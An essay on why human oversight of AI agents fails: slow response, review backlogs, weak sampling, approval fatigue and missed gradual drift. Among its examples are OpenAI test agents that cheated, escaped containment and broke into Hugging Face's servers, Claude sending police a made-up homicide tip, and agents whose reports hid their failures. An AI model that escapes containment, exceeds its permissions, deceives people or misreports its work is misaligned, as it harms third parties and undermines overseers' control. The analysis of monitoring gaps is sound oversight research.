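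Knight's losses grew fairly steadily, averaging something like $10 million a minute, although the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell the unwanted shares. When losses grow steadily, responding in half the time roughly halves them. If Knight's losses had grown like the fault that doubles every minute, that faster response would have prevented nearly all of them.

An automatic limit on Knight's total exposure could have stopped the orders before anyone understood them. The SEC found that Knight had not connected its limits to its order flow in a way that could stop orders. Knight's position monitor also relied on people to watch it.

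### Citigroup's mistaken order

Citigroup had both kinds of control, and its mistake in May 2022 shows how differently they work in the time available to stop a process. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, described the case in its final notice to Citigroup Global Markets (2024).

On 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million and instead created one worth $444 billion. Citigroup's hard blocks, the controls that could stop an order outright, blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was supposed to sell it gradually over the rest of the day.

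Other controls only produced warnings. A pop-up window listed 711 of them, but the trader could see just the first 18 lines without scrolling and could dismiss them all without reading the rest. The trader cancelled the order about 15 minutes later. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, and some share indices had dropped for a few minutes.

The hard blocks worked however little time there was, because they did not need a human response. The pop-up involved a person but did not ensure that the person understood the order. Once the selling began, noticing the problem and passing on the warning took up most of the remaining time. The FCA found that Citigroup's live monitoring was ineffective and that staff took too long to escalate alerts about the trades.

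The algorithm sold slowly, which prevented a much larger loss. It had sold less than 1 per cent of the $189 billion when the trader cancelled. If it had tried to sell everything at once, cancelling after a quarter of an hour might have been far too late.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and some of the agents tried to cheat. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet.

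The timeline below combines the event log in OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from a closed environment | An OpenAI team saw some of this at around the same time |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the scan to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it |
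| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| Early 12 July | Had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face servers | |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action in the reconstruction | Hugging Face had cut off network access |
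| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
| 19 July | Gained further access inside OpenAI | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its part in it |

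Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* reports 17,613 recorded actions over nearly four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents took 7,677 of them on 11 July, the busiest day, or one every 11 seconds. Some actions came in bursts, and Hugging Face probably did not recover every action, but the pace was still far slower than Knight's 1,500 trades a second. A person who knew that a particular action was harmful would often have had time to respond to it.

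Understanding the attack was harder. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents took part. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the pseudonymous writer skybrian quotes Hugging Face's engineers as saying that most of the actions led nowhere and that the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures.

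#### Hugging Face's response

The agents gained administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face servers less than 13 hours after running their first command on one. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the events ends about 46 hours after that command, by which time the company had cut the agents off. Hugging Face would have had to respond more than three times as fast to prevent them from gaining administrator access.

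Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday at the earliest, at least 31 of the 46 hours passed before anyone at Hugging Face knew about the attack.

The detection itself relied on AI. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the company says that correlating several signals revealed the attack. But according to noze's account of the later technical report, several security tools produced signals that nobody connected or raised in severity while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be right if the system made the connection late. The intrusion took place largely over a weekend, and Hugging Face says it has since changed its system so that serious alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that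 the weakest point may have been the handoff from the software to a person.

AI helped more clearly with the next stage. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and says that they did in hours what would usually take days. This stage was also delayed, though it is not known for how long. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company first tried commercial models from Anthropic, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own computers.

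#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI had much more time to act. Its staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the agents ran their first command at Hugging Face. They investigated, traced the activity to the right test and decided that the test could continue. They had noticed the activity and understood at least part of it in time to intervene, but because they let the test continue, the remaining time passed. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

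The decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks now, because the agents were taking a hacking test and on-call staff had reason to expect some behaviour that looked like hacking. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July how significant the communication between agents was.

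On 19 July, OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes to get from the alert to the first steps towards stopping the tests. In that time, the agents gained control of a machine outside their container and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. OpenAI did not connect any of this with Hugging Face until the next day, after it had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, reports that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder it was investigating had used them. The attack on Hugging Face had ended a week before OpenAI made the connection.

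OpenAI has since decided that its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. For the most severe alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the activity. The agents needed 13 hours at Hugging Face, so a response in about an hour would leave a comfortable margin.

The second limit matters more for a case like the June alert, which reached people who then let the test continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to pause. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident in detail, and the next one may look different.

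Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers, but nobody can take back the private source code and datasets that the agents copied. The worst outcomes did not happen, partly because the agents were not trying to cause them. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer, told Forlini that the agents ran destructive commands on the company's cloud systems only as simulations. An attacker who wanted to destroy data would have had administrator access for more than a day before Hugging Face cut it off.

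## Many actions and few reviewers

An overseer who is quick enough to stop any one harmful action may still never see it, because too many other actions need attention first. Hugging Face's record of the July intrusion contains 17,613 actions. At half a minute each, one person would need 147 hours to read them, or almost four working weeks. A louder alarm would not help, because it would not increase the number of actions a person can review.

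### How a backlog grows

Suppose an agent takes 60 actions an hour and a reviewer needs a minute and a half to check each one. The reviewer's capacity is then 40 actions an hour. If λ (lambda) is the rate at which actions arrive and μ (mu) is the review capacity, the backlog after a time *t* is

B(t) = (λ − μ) · t

After an eight-hour day, 160 actions are still unread, and the reviewer needs four hours to read them. An action taken at the end of the day therefore waits four hours for review, so the volume of actions also makes review slower. If mistakes become irreversible after an hour, the reviewer is too late to reverse mistakes in almost everything the agent does after the second hour of the first day.

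Reviewers who can only just keep up are also slow. When actions arrive at random and some take much longer to check than others, the average time from an action to the end of its review is

T = 1/(μ − λ)

If reviewers can handle 40 actions an hour, the average wait is 3 minutes when 20 actions arrive each hour, 15 minutes when 36 arrive and an hour when 39 arrive. A steadier flow would shorten these waits, but a team that has to respond quickly still needs spare capacity, which managers may mistake for idleness.

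A company with too few reviewers can hire more, but if it keeps adding agents it will run short again. If it doesn't hire more, the reviewers have to skim, check a sample or make the agent wait. With a human in the loop, the agent waits, so it slows to 40 actions an hour and no backlog forms. The company loses a third of the agent's speed, and the reviewer is under constant pressure to click faster.

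### Reading everything

Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019). He estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. Output speed depends on the model and on how busy its servers are. At 80 tokens a second, a round figure used here for illustration, a model writes 3,600 words a minute, about 15 times as fast as a person reads.

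At that rate, an agent that writes for an hour without a break produces 15 hours of reading. A thousand such agents would keep about 15,000 people reading at once. If the agents ran day and night and each reader worked 40 hours a week, the company would need more than 60,000 readers.

Real agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to run or websites to load. If they wrote only a quarter of the time, about four readers could keep up with one agent, and about 3,800 could keep up with a thousand. But 238 words a minute is a speed for reading ordinary prose, and people have to read much more slowly to find mistakes in computer code.

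AI companies already keep far more records than their staff could read. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search through roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for signs that the models had reached the internet. Software picked out 9.2 million of them, and Anthropic's model Claude reviewed those. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 850 working years to do the same review.

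An overseer can save time by reading the agent's own summary of what it did. But the summary may be wrong, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents wrote reports that concealed their failures.

### Checking a sample

Reviewers who cannot read everything can read a random part of it. If they check a share *q* of all actions, and the agent repeats a fault *n* times, the chance of catching it at least once is

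P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

This assumes that they pick each action independently and recognise the fault when they see it. If they check 1 per cent of actions, the chances are:

| Times the fault occurs | Chance of catching it at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |

Sampling works well for faults that are common and do little harm individually. Suppose reviewers check 1 per cent of a customer-service agent's actions, and the agent wrongly refunds $20 ten times a day. The reviewers have about an even chance of noticing within a week, by which time the company has lost about $1,400. If the agent deletes the customer database once, they have a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Doubling the sample would lower that only to 98 per cent.

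People also overlook faults in the actions they check. If the reviewers recognise this fault only half the time, they need 139 repetitions for an even chance of catching it, instead of 69. The repetitions also have to be spread across sessions. If all 69 happen in one session, and the reviewers read 1 per cent of sessions from start to finish, the chance of catching any of them is 1 per cent.

A clean sample can be falsely reassuring. If 300 randomly chosen actions contain no faults, the reviewers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of all actions are faulty. If a company's agents take a million actions a month, nearly 10,000 of those actions could still be faulty.

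Reviewers can do much better by choosing what to check. If payments, deletions and messages to outsiders make up 1 per cent of the actions, the same effort covers all of them. Kai, an engineer whom Anthropic quotes in *Running auto mode in production*, does roughly this. He runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but switches back to reviewing each action when the work touches other teams.

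This only works if reviewers know which records to check. Before its search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had left out some others in which Claude also had access, including one that contained a break-in from January 2026. Anthropic did not discover the gap until August.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

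On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

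Anyone who read that message would probably have seen the problem within seconds. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and called the delay "unacceptable".

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The tip therefore seems to have done no harm to the investigation, though not because of Anthropic's oversight. If the form had worked as intended, detectives could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic read the log.

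Reviewers who checked only risky actions might have missed it too. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out sending forms, so a reviewer working from the same list could easily have missed this one.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour.

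### Watching for rare events

Adding reviewers helps less than their number would imply if they stop paying attention. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed signs of submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face one step a second. The person watching had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps at once, which happened twelve times in each half-hour.

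In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth reported on people who watched a pointer for two hours to spot double jumps. They missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. The task didn't require great speed or understanding, but fewer than 1 per cent of the pointer's movements were double jumps.

Mackworth could prevent most of the decline by giving people a rest every half-hour or by telling them each time whether they had caught the signal. People who oversee AI agents rarely get that feedback. Someone who approves a harmful action may not learn it was harmful until the damage appears.

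In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not brake in time. The operator had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash.

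Those 5.6 seconds are about twice the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber's supervision of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one the previous autumn. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the video. The managers had the same problem as the operator, since nearly all of the video would have shown an uneventful drive.

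### Approving without reading

Permission requests are supposed to keep an overseer involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

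A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them. To find out whether reviewers are reading the requests, someone has to plant one that they should refuse.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one ordinary permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text was different. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

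The decline resembles the one Mackworth found, but his participants began by catching about 85 per cent of the signals, while Anthropic's testers began by catching only 17 per cent. Fatigue can therefore explain only a small part of the result. Most testers apparently weren't reading the requests closely from the start, so more frequent breaks would not have helped much.

The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support a commercial decision to replace most of the requests with an automatic check. But even if ordinary users were three times as careful as the testers, they would approve about 59 per cent of such commands.

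Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used a mode that skips the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Experienced users also oversee the agent differently. An Anthropic study, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in around 9 per cent. Experienced users also approved everything automatically in more of their sessions than new users, who did so in about 20 per cent of theirs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*. With practice, then, people tend to move from being in the loop (approving each action) to being on the loop (monitoring the agent and intervening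 when needed).

This could be a sensible use of limited attention, because one well-timed interruption may prevent more harm than fifty automatic clicks. But the figures do not show why people interrupted. Some may have spotted a danger, while others may have changed their minds. The Decoder treats the increase as small, and even experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interrupting. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible.

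People are more critical when they have something larger to judge. Claude Code can propose a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of these plans. Many of the rejections were probably about taste rather than safety. Still, a plan covers many actions, so a user can reasonably spend several minutes reviewing it.

### Whether agents make their overseers worse

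Mitchell and colleagues argue that much of this inattention comes from the way companies design agents. The same person has to both get a job done with the agent and guard against its mistakes. To guard against them well, that person would have to follow the agent's reasoning, plans, choice of tools and messages to other programs, which all appear quickly and in different places.

People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to agree with it more often if they see it before forming their own view. People who rarely need to step in know less about the work when they do. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer",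 a claim that also covers the loss of skill over years.

They describe a feedback loop that could make things worse, even if no developer intends it. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their systems. Tired reviewers approve confident summaries and simple-looking plans more readily, so training on their approvals may produce more of both, which would give reviewers even less reason to look closely.

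The evidence for the shortcuts is fairly direct, and Anthropic's planted commands strengthen it. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has happened in any deployed agent. Some of their other evidence is less closely related, for example a finding of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

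Several of their remedies would give reviewers fewer and better decisions. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, or ask for approval only when an action has serious consequences. Others are meant to keep reviewers alert. A company could rotate staff, or have them write down their own view before they see the agent's. It could also plant known errors regularly and give a break or more training to anyone who misses one. Planted errors would give reviewers some of the feedback that helped Mackworth's participants.

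These measures have drawbacks, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Recording how long people take to approve actions is a form of workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to satisfy the measure without thinking harder. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Claude Code figures suggest that people do adapt, but partly by turning off the safeguards.

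Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools are necessary but not enough to solve the problem, because an explanation can itself be wrong or lead people to trust the agent more than they should. Anthropic nevertheless responded to approval fatigue mostly with a tool, software that now makes most of the decisions users used to click through. The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for matters that need no judgement, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

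### Whether checking repeats the work

Even an alert reviewer with a well-designed screen needs time to check an AI system's work. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that the time this takes defeats the purpose of many AI systems. Their main example is policing.

They accept that people can oversee narrow AI, such as a system that assigns a person a risk score. Researchers have measured how often such scores are wrong, and the officer using the score doesn't have to redo the calculation but adds knowledge of the case that the system lacks.

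A general-purpose model that summarises a case file does analytical work that a police officer would otherwise do. Relins and Birks argue that to find a mistake in the summary, the officer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently. An officer who already knows the analysis doesn't need the summary, and working it out repeats the work the model was meant to save. A police force therefore cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful human review. Relins and Birks recommend that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until there are methods and evidence for judging it in policing.

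An obvious reply is that checking is often much cheaper than doing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Suppose a job takes a person a time *d*, checking the AI's version takes *c*, and a share *p* of the versions fail the check, so that the person has to do the job from scratch. If the check catches every error, using the AI saves time when

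c + p·d < d

If a job takes a person an hour, checking the AI's version takes ten minutes, and one version in five fails and has to be redone by hand, the person spends an average of 10 + 12 = 22 minutes per job. If the check takes 50 minutes, the average is 62 minutes, two minutes longer than doing the job without the AI.

Case files can easily fall into the second group. If a summary of a 12,000-word file cites a page for each statement, an officer can check any one statement in about a minute. But to be sure the summary omits nothing important, the officer has to read the whole file, which takes 50 minutes at 238 words a minute. The reply therefore works best when a correct answer is easy to recognise and the reviewer can see everything needed to judge it.

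Code is often easy to test, but Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein in which code that passed automatic tests was frequently still unfit for use. The tests covered only what someone had thought to measure.

Their argument is also about whether work is correct, and overseers can often prevent harm without establishing that. For example, an overseer can see that an AI model should not be posing as a witness to a murder without knowing who committed it. But some harmful outputs look ordinary. In one of Relins and Birks's examples, a supervisor relies on a summary of an incident report to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. If the summary omits the crucial detail, the supervisor cannot see the omission without checking the original report.

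## Why slow change escapes notice

Reviewers who recognise every error in the cases they check can still miss a slow rise in the number of errors. A small shift is hard to tell from random variation, people's perception and standards adjust to it, and organisations lose track of the original level.

### Telling a small shift from chance

Suppose a company knows from long experience that its AI system gets 1 per cent of cases wrong. Staff check 50 random cases a day, so they find three or four errors in an average week. If they find six one week, the system might have got worse, but they would find six or more about one week in seven even if it hadn't changed.

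To settle the matter they need more cases. If the old error rate is p₀ and the new one is p₁, the number they need is roughly

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, meaning that staff look only for a rise and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise.

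| Change in error rate | Checked cases needed | Time at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 790 | 16 days |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 | 8 weeks |
| 1% to 1.1% | about 63,000 | three and a half years |
| 0.01% to 0.02% | about 80,000 | almost four and a half years |

Halving the size of the shift roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the shift. A shift one-tenth as large would take 100 times as many cases if nothing else changed. Here it takes about 80 times as many, because error counts vary more at a 2 per cent rate than at 1.1 per cent, which raises the number needed for the larger shift.

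An answer that takes three and a half years will probably arrive after the developer has replaced the model. The last row is more worrying. If one case in 10,000 does serious damage and that rate doubles, the company's reviewers will need over four years to establish the increase.

Checking more cases greatly shortens the delay. If staff checked 5,000 a day, they could establish the rise to 1.1 per cent in 13 days. A popular AI system handles far more cases than that, so the limit is how many staff can check. A company with too little review capacity to catch individual faults will therefore also be slow to notice drift.

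The formula also assumes that staff choose the sample size in advance and test once, but managers want to know every month whether things are getting worse. If staff test each month's cases separately, they discard the evidence from earlier months, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### The cumulative-sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page proposed a better method, the cumulative-sum (cusum) chart, in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954). The chart keeps a running total of small excesses, so a run of slightly bad results eventually triggers an alarm. It is now a standard way to watch for drift.

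To use one, the company would follow these steps:

1. Fix a target. At 1 per cent, staff expect 10 errors in every 1,000 checked cases, which is 20 days' work.
2. Choose an allowance, the excess to ignore each time. Here it is 1.5 errors.
3. After each period, take the number of errors, subtract 11.5 (the target plus the allowance) and add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
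4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, here 16.

In symbols, S is the running total, x the latest count, μ₀ the target, k the allowance and h the limit:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

Here is an invented example in which the error rate starts to rise in the fourth period:

| Period | Errors | Errors minus 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2.5 | 0 |
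| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 13 | +1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 11 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 16 | +4.5 | 8 |
| 8 | 13 | +1.5 | 9.5 |
| 9 | 15 | +3.5 | 13 |
| 10 | 12 | +0.5 | 13.5 |
| 11 | 16 | +4.5 | 18 (alarm) |

No single count in the table is alarming. Even at the old rate, staff would find 16 or more errors in about one period in twenty. The Shewhart chart, an older method, compares each count separately with a limit, usually three standard deviations from the target. Here that limit is just over 19 errors, so the chart would have raised no alarm.

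The software company JMP has published average waiting times for both charts, using settings close to these. When nothing has changed, the cusum gives a false alarm about once in 465 periods, or every 25 years in this example. If the error rate rises by half a standard deviation (from 1 to about 1.16 per cent), the cusum takes 38 periods on average, or two years, to detect it, and the Shewhart chart takes eight and a half years. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for a sudden jump of three standard deviations, so it makes sense to use both. *Combined Shewhart-Cusum Control Chart for Improved Quality Control in Clinical Chemistry* (Westgard, Groth and colleagues, 1977) recommended this for medical laboratories and showed that staff could do it by hand on the charts they already had.

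A faster alarm also gives more false alarms. The usual approach, described in the documentation of the statistics package SAS, is to choose *h* and *k* so that the average wait for an alarm is long when nothing has changed and short when something has. Lowering the limit in this example from about five standard deviations to four would cut the wait for the half-deviation rise from two years to a year and a half, but a false alarm would come every nine years instead of every 25. If the company had 100 such charts, it would get a false alarm about every five weeks instead of every three months.

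A cusum is limited by the information in the cases. Even with its allowance tuned to catch a rise in the error rate from 1 to 1.1 per cent, at 50 cases a day it would take about three years on average to signal it. It also depends entirely on its target, so somebody has to know that the old rate was 1 per cent, and the people counting errors have to keep using the same definition of "error".

### Changes too gradual to see

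People are poor at noticing gradual change even when it is large and in plain view. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which something changed. When one version instantly replaced the other, people found 97 per cent of the objects that appeared or disappeared and 92 per cent of the colour changes.

The researchers then made the same changes fade in over 12 seconds. New participants, who knew something was changing and were looking for it, found 64 per cent of the added or removed objects but only 31 per cent of the colour changes. Larger changes were no easier to find. Another group saw only one version of each photograph and guessed what might change colour. They were right 20 per cent of the time, so some of the 31 per cent of colour changes found were probably lucky guesses.

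People probably miss gradual changes because these don't produce the flicker that draws the eye to a sudden change. They could still see the fading object if they happened to be looking at it.

An interruption helped people notice the colour changes. They found 41 per cent of them when a blank screen separated the old photograph from the new one, perhaps because they knew they would have to remember the first picture. One participant in a pilot study came up with a similar strategy on her own. She studied the opening image, closed her eyes until the end and then compared the final image with the one she remembered.

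The pilot participant's trick carries over well to AI oversight, although looking at a photograph for twelve seconds is very different from overseeing an AI system for years, and a monthly report has no exact equivalent of a flicker on the retina. In the earlier grocery example, a parent who compares each order with last week's sees a rise of 1 per cent, but comparing the first order with the fifty-second shows that the bill has grown by two-thirds.

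### Standards that move

An overseer also needs a steady idea of what counts as a fault. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues tested whether people can keep such an idea steady in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018). In their first study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each dot was blue. For some of them, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

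The effect persisted even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered $10 to each of the five most consistent participants. The same thing happened with more complex judgements. As threatening faces became rare, people judged more neutral faces to be threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

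The most relevant study for slow harm is the one in which blue dots became more common, rising from 6 to 50 per cent. People's idea of blue narrowed, and they rejected dots they had earlier accepted as blue. If reviewers behave like this with an AI system's faults, they will stop counting borderline cases as the faults multiply, and the recorded error rate will rise less than the true one. But the change in the experiment was much larger and faster than a drift from 1 to 2 per cent, so the effect in practice could be small.

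Feedback on whether they were right also affects people's judgments. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, who each did it with and without feedback. Without feedback, people called more dots blue as blue became rare, as in the earlier experiment. With feedback after every dot, they called fewer dots blue. The researchers suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "not blue" and start answering "blue" more, while people with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious about answering "blue".

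That caution is harmful when the rare item is dangerous. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 publications on searching for targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other things hardly changed. Feedback on every trial increased this reluctance. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that the pooled figure is too high.

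These findings complicate the case for feedback. Mackworth's participants, who watched a clock for double jumps, did better when they were told whether they had caught each one. But when faults are rare, reviewers who get accurate feedback mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets afterwards. A company that plants errors to keep its reviewers alert may therefore do better to cluster them than to spread them out.

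Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers behind the dot experiments, said in a Harvard release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that "simply being aware of this problem is not sufficient to prevent it". He thought institutions might need mechanisms to guard against it, but said no one yet knew what would work. One simple way to check whether the standard has moved would be to mix cases that reviewers graded two years ago into today's pile, unmarked, and compare the old and new grades.

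### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured outside the laboratory how fast people's idea of normal changes. They counted the posts about weather, by county and week, among 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They then compared the counts with local temperatures, using 1981 to 1990 as the reference period.

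People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and season. But they posted less about it if their county had already had several years of similar weather, and after about five years of unusual cold, they no longer remarked on it. This suggests that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the more recent of those years.

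Moore and colleagues tested whether people posted less about the weather because they had adapted and no longer minded it. They measured the mood of posts that did not mention weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years, so people had stopped remarking on weather that still made them unhappy. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public, and not posting about something is different from not noticing it, but a survey could not easily match the scale of this evidence.

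A moving baseline can also keep a control chart from detecting slow change. Suppose the company resets its target every month to the average error rate over the past year. If the true rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, it will stay only about 0.05 points above the target. That is half an error per 1,000 cases, well within the allowance of 1.5, so the running total keeps dropping back to zero. After ten years the error rate has doubled, and the chart has probably given no useful warning. This mistake is easy to make because updating the target seems like good practice.

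People notice slow trends more easily when something marks a break with the past. Hyde and Albarracín (2023) found in *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* that each day that broke a local heat record made Americans more likely to think excessive heat was getting worse, even after allowing for the temperatures themselves.

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed 799 people 80 years of data from a fictional town. Some saw a graph of average winter temperatures, while others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The trends were equally strong, but people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. In a follow-up experiment, neither set of data contained a sudden shift, but 73 per cent of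 people who saw the lake data thought they could see one, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw temperatures.

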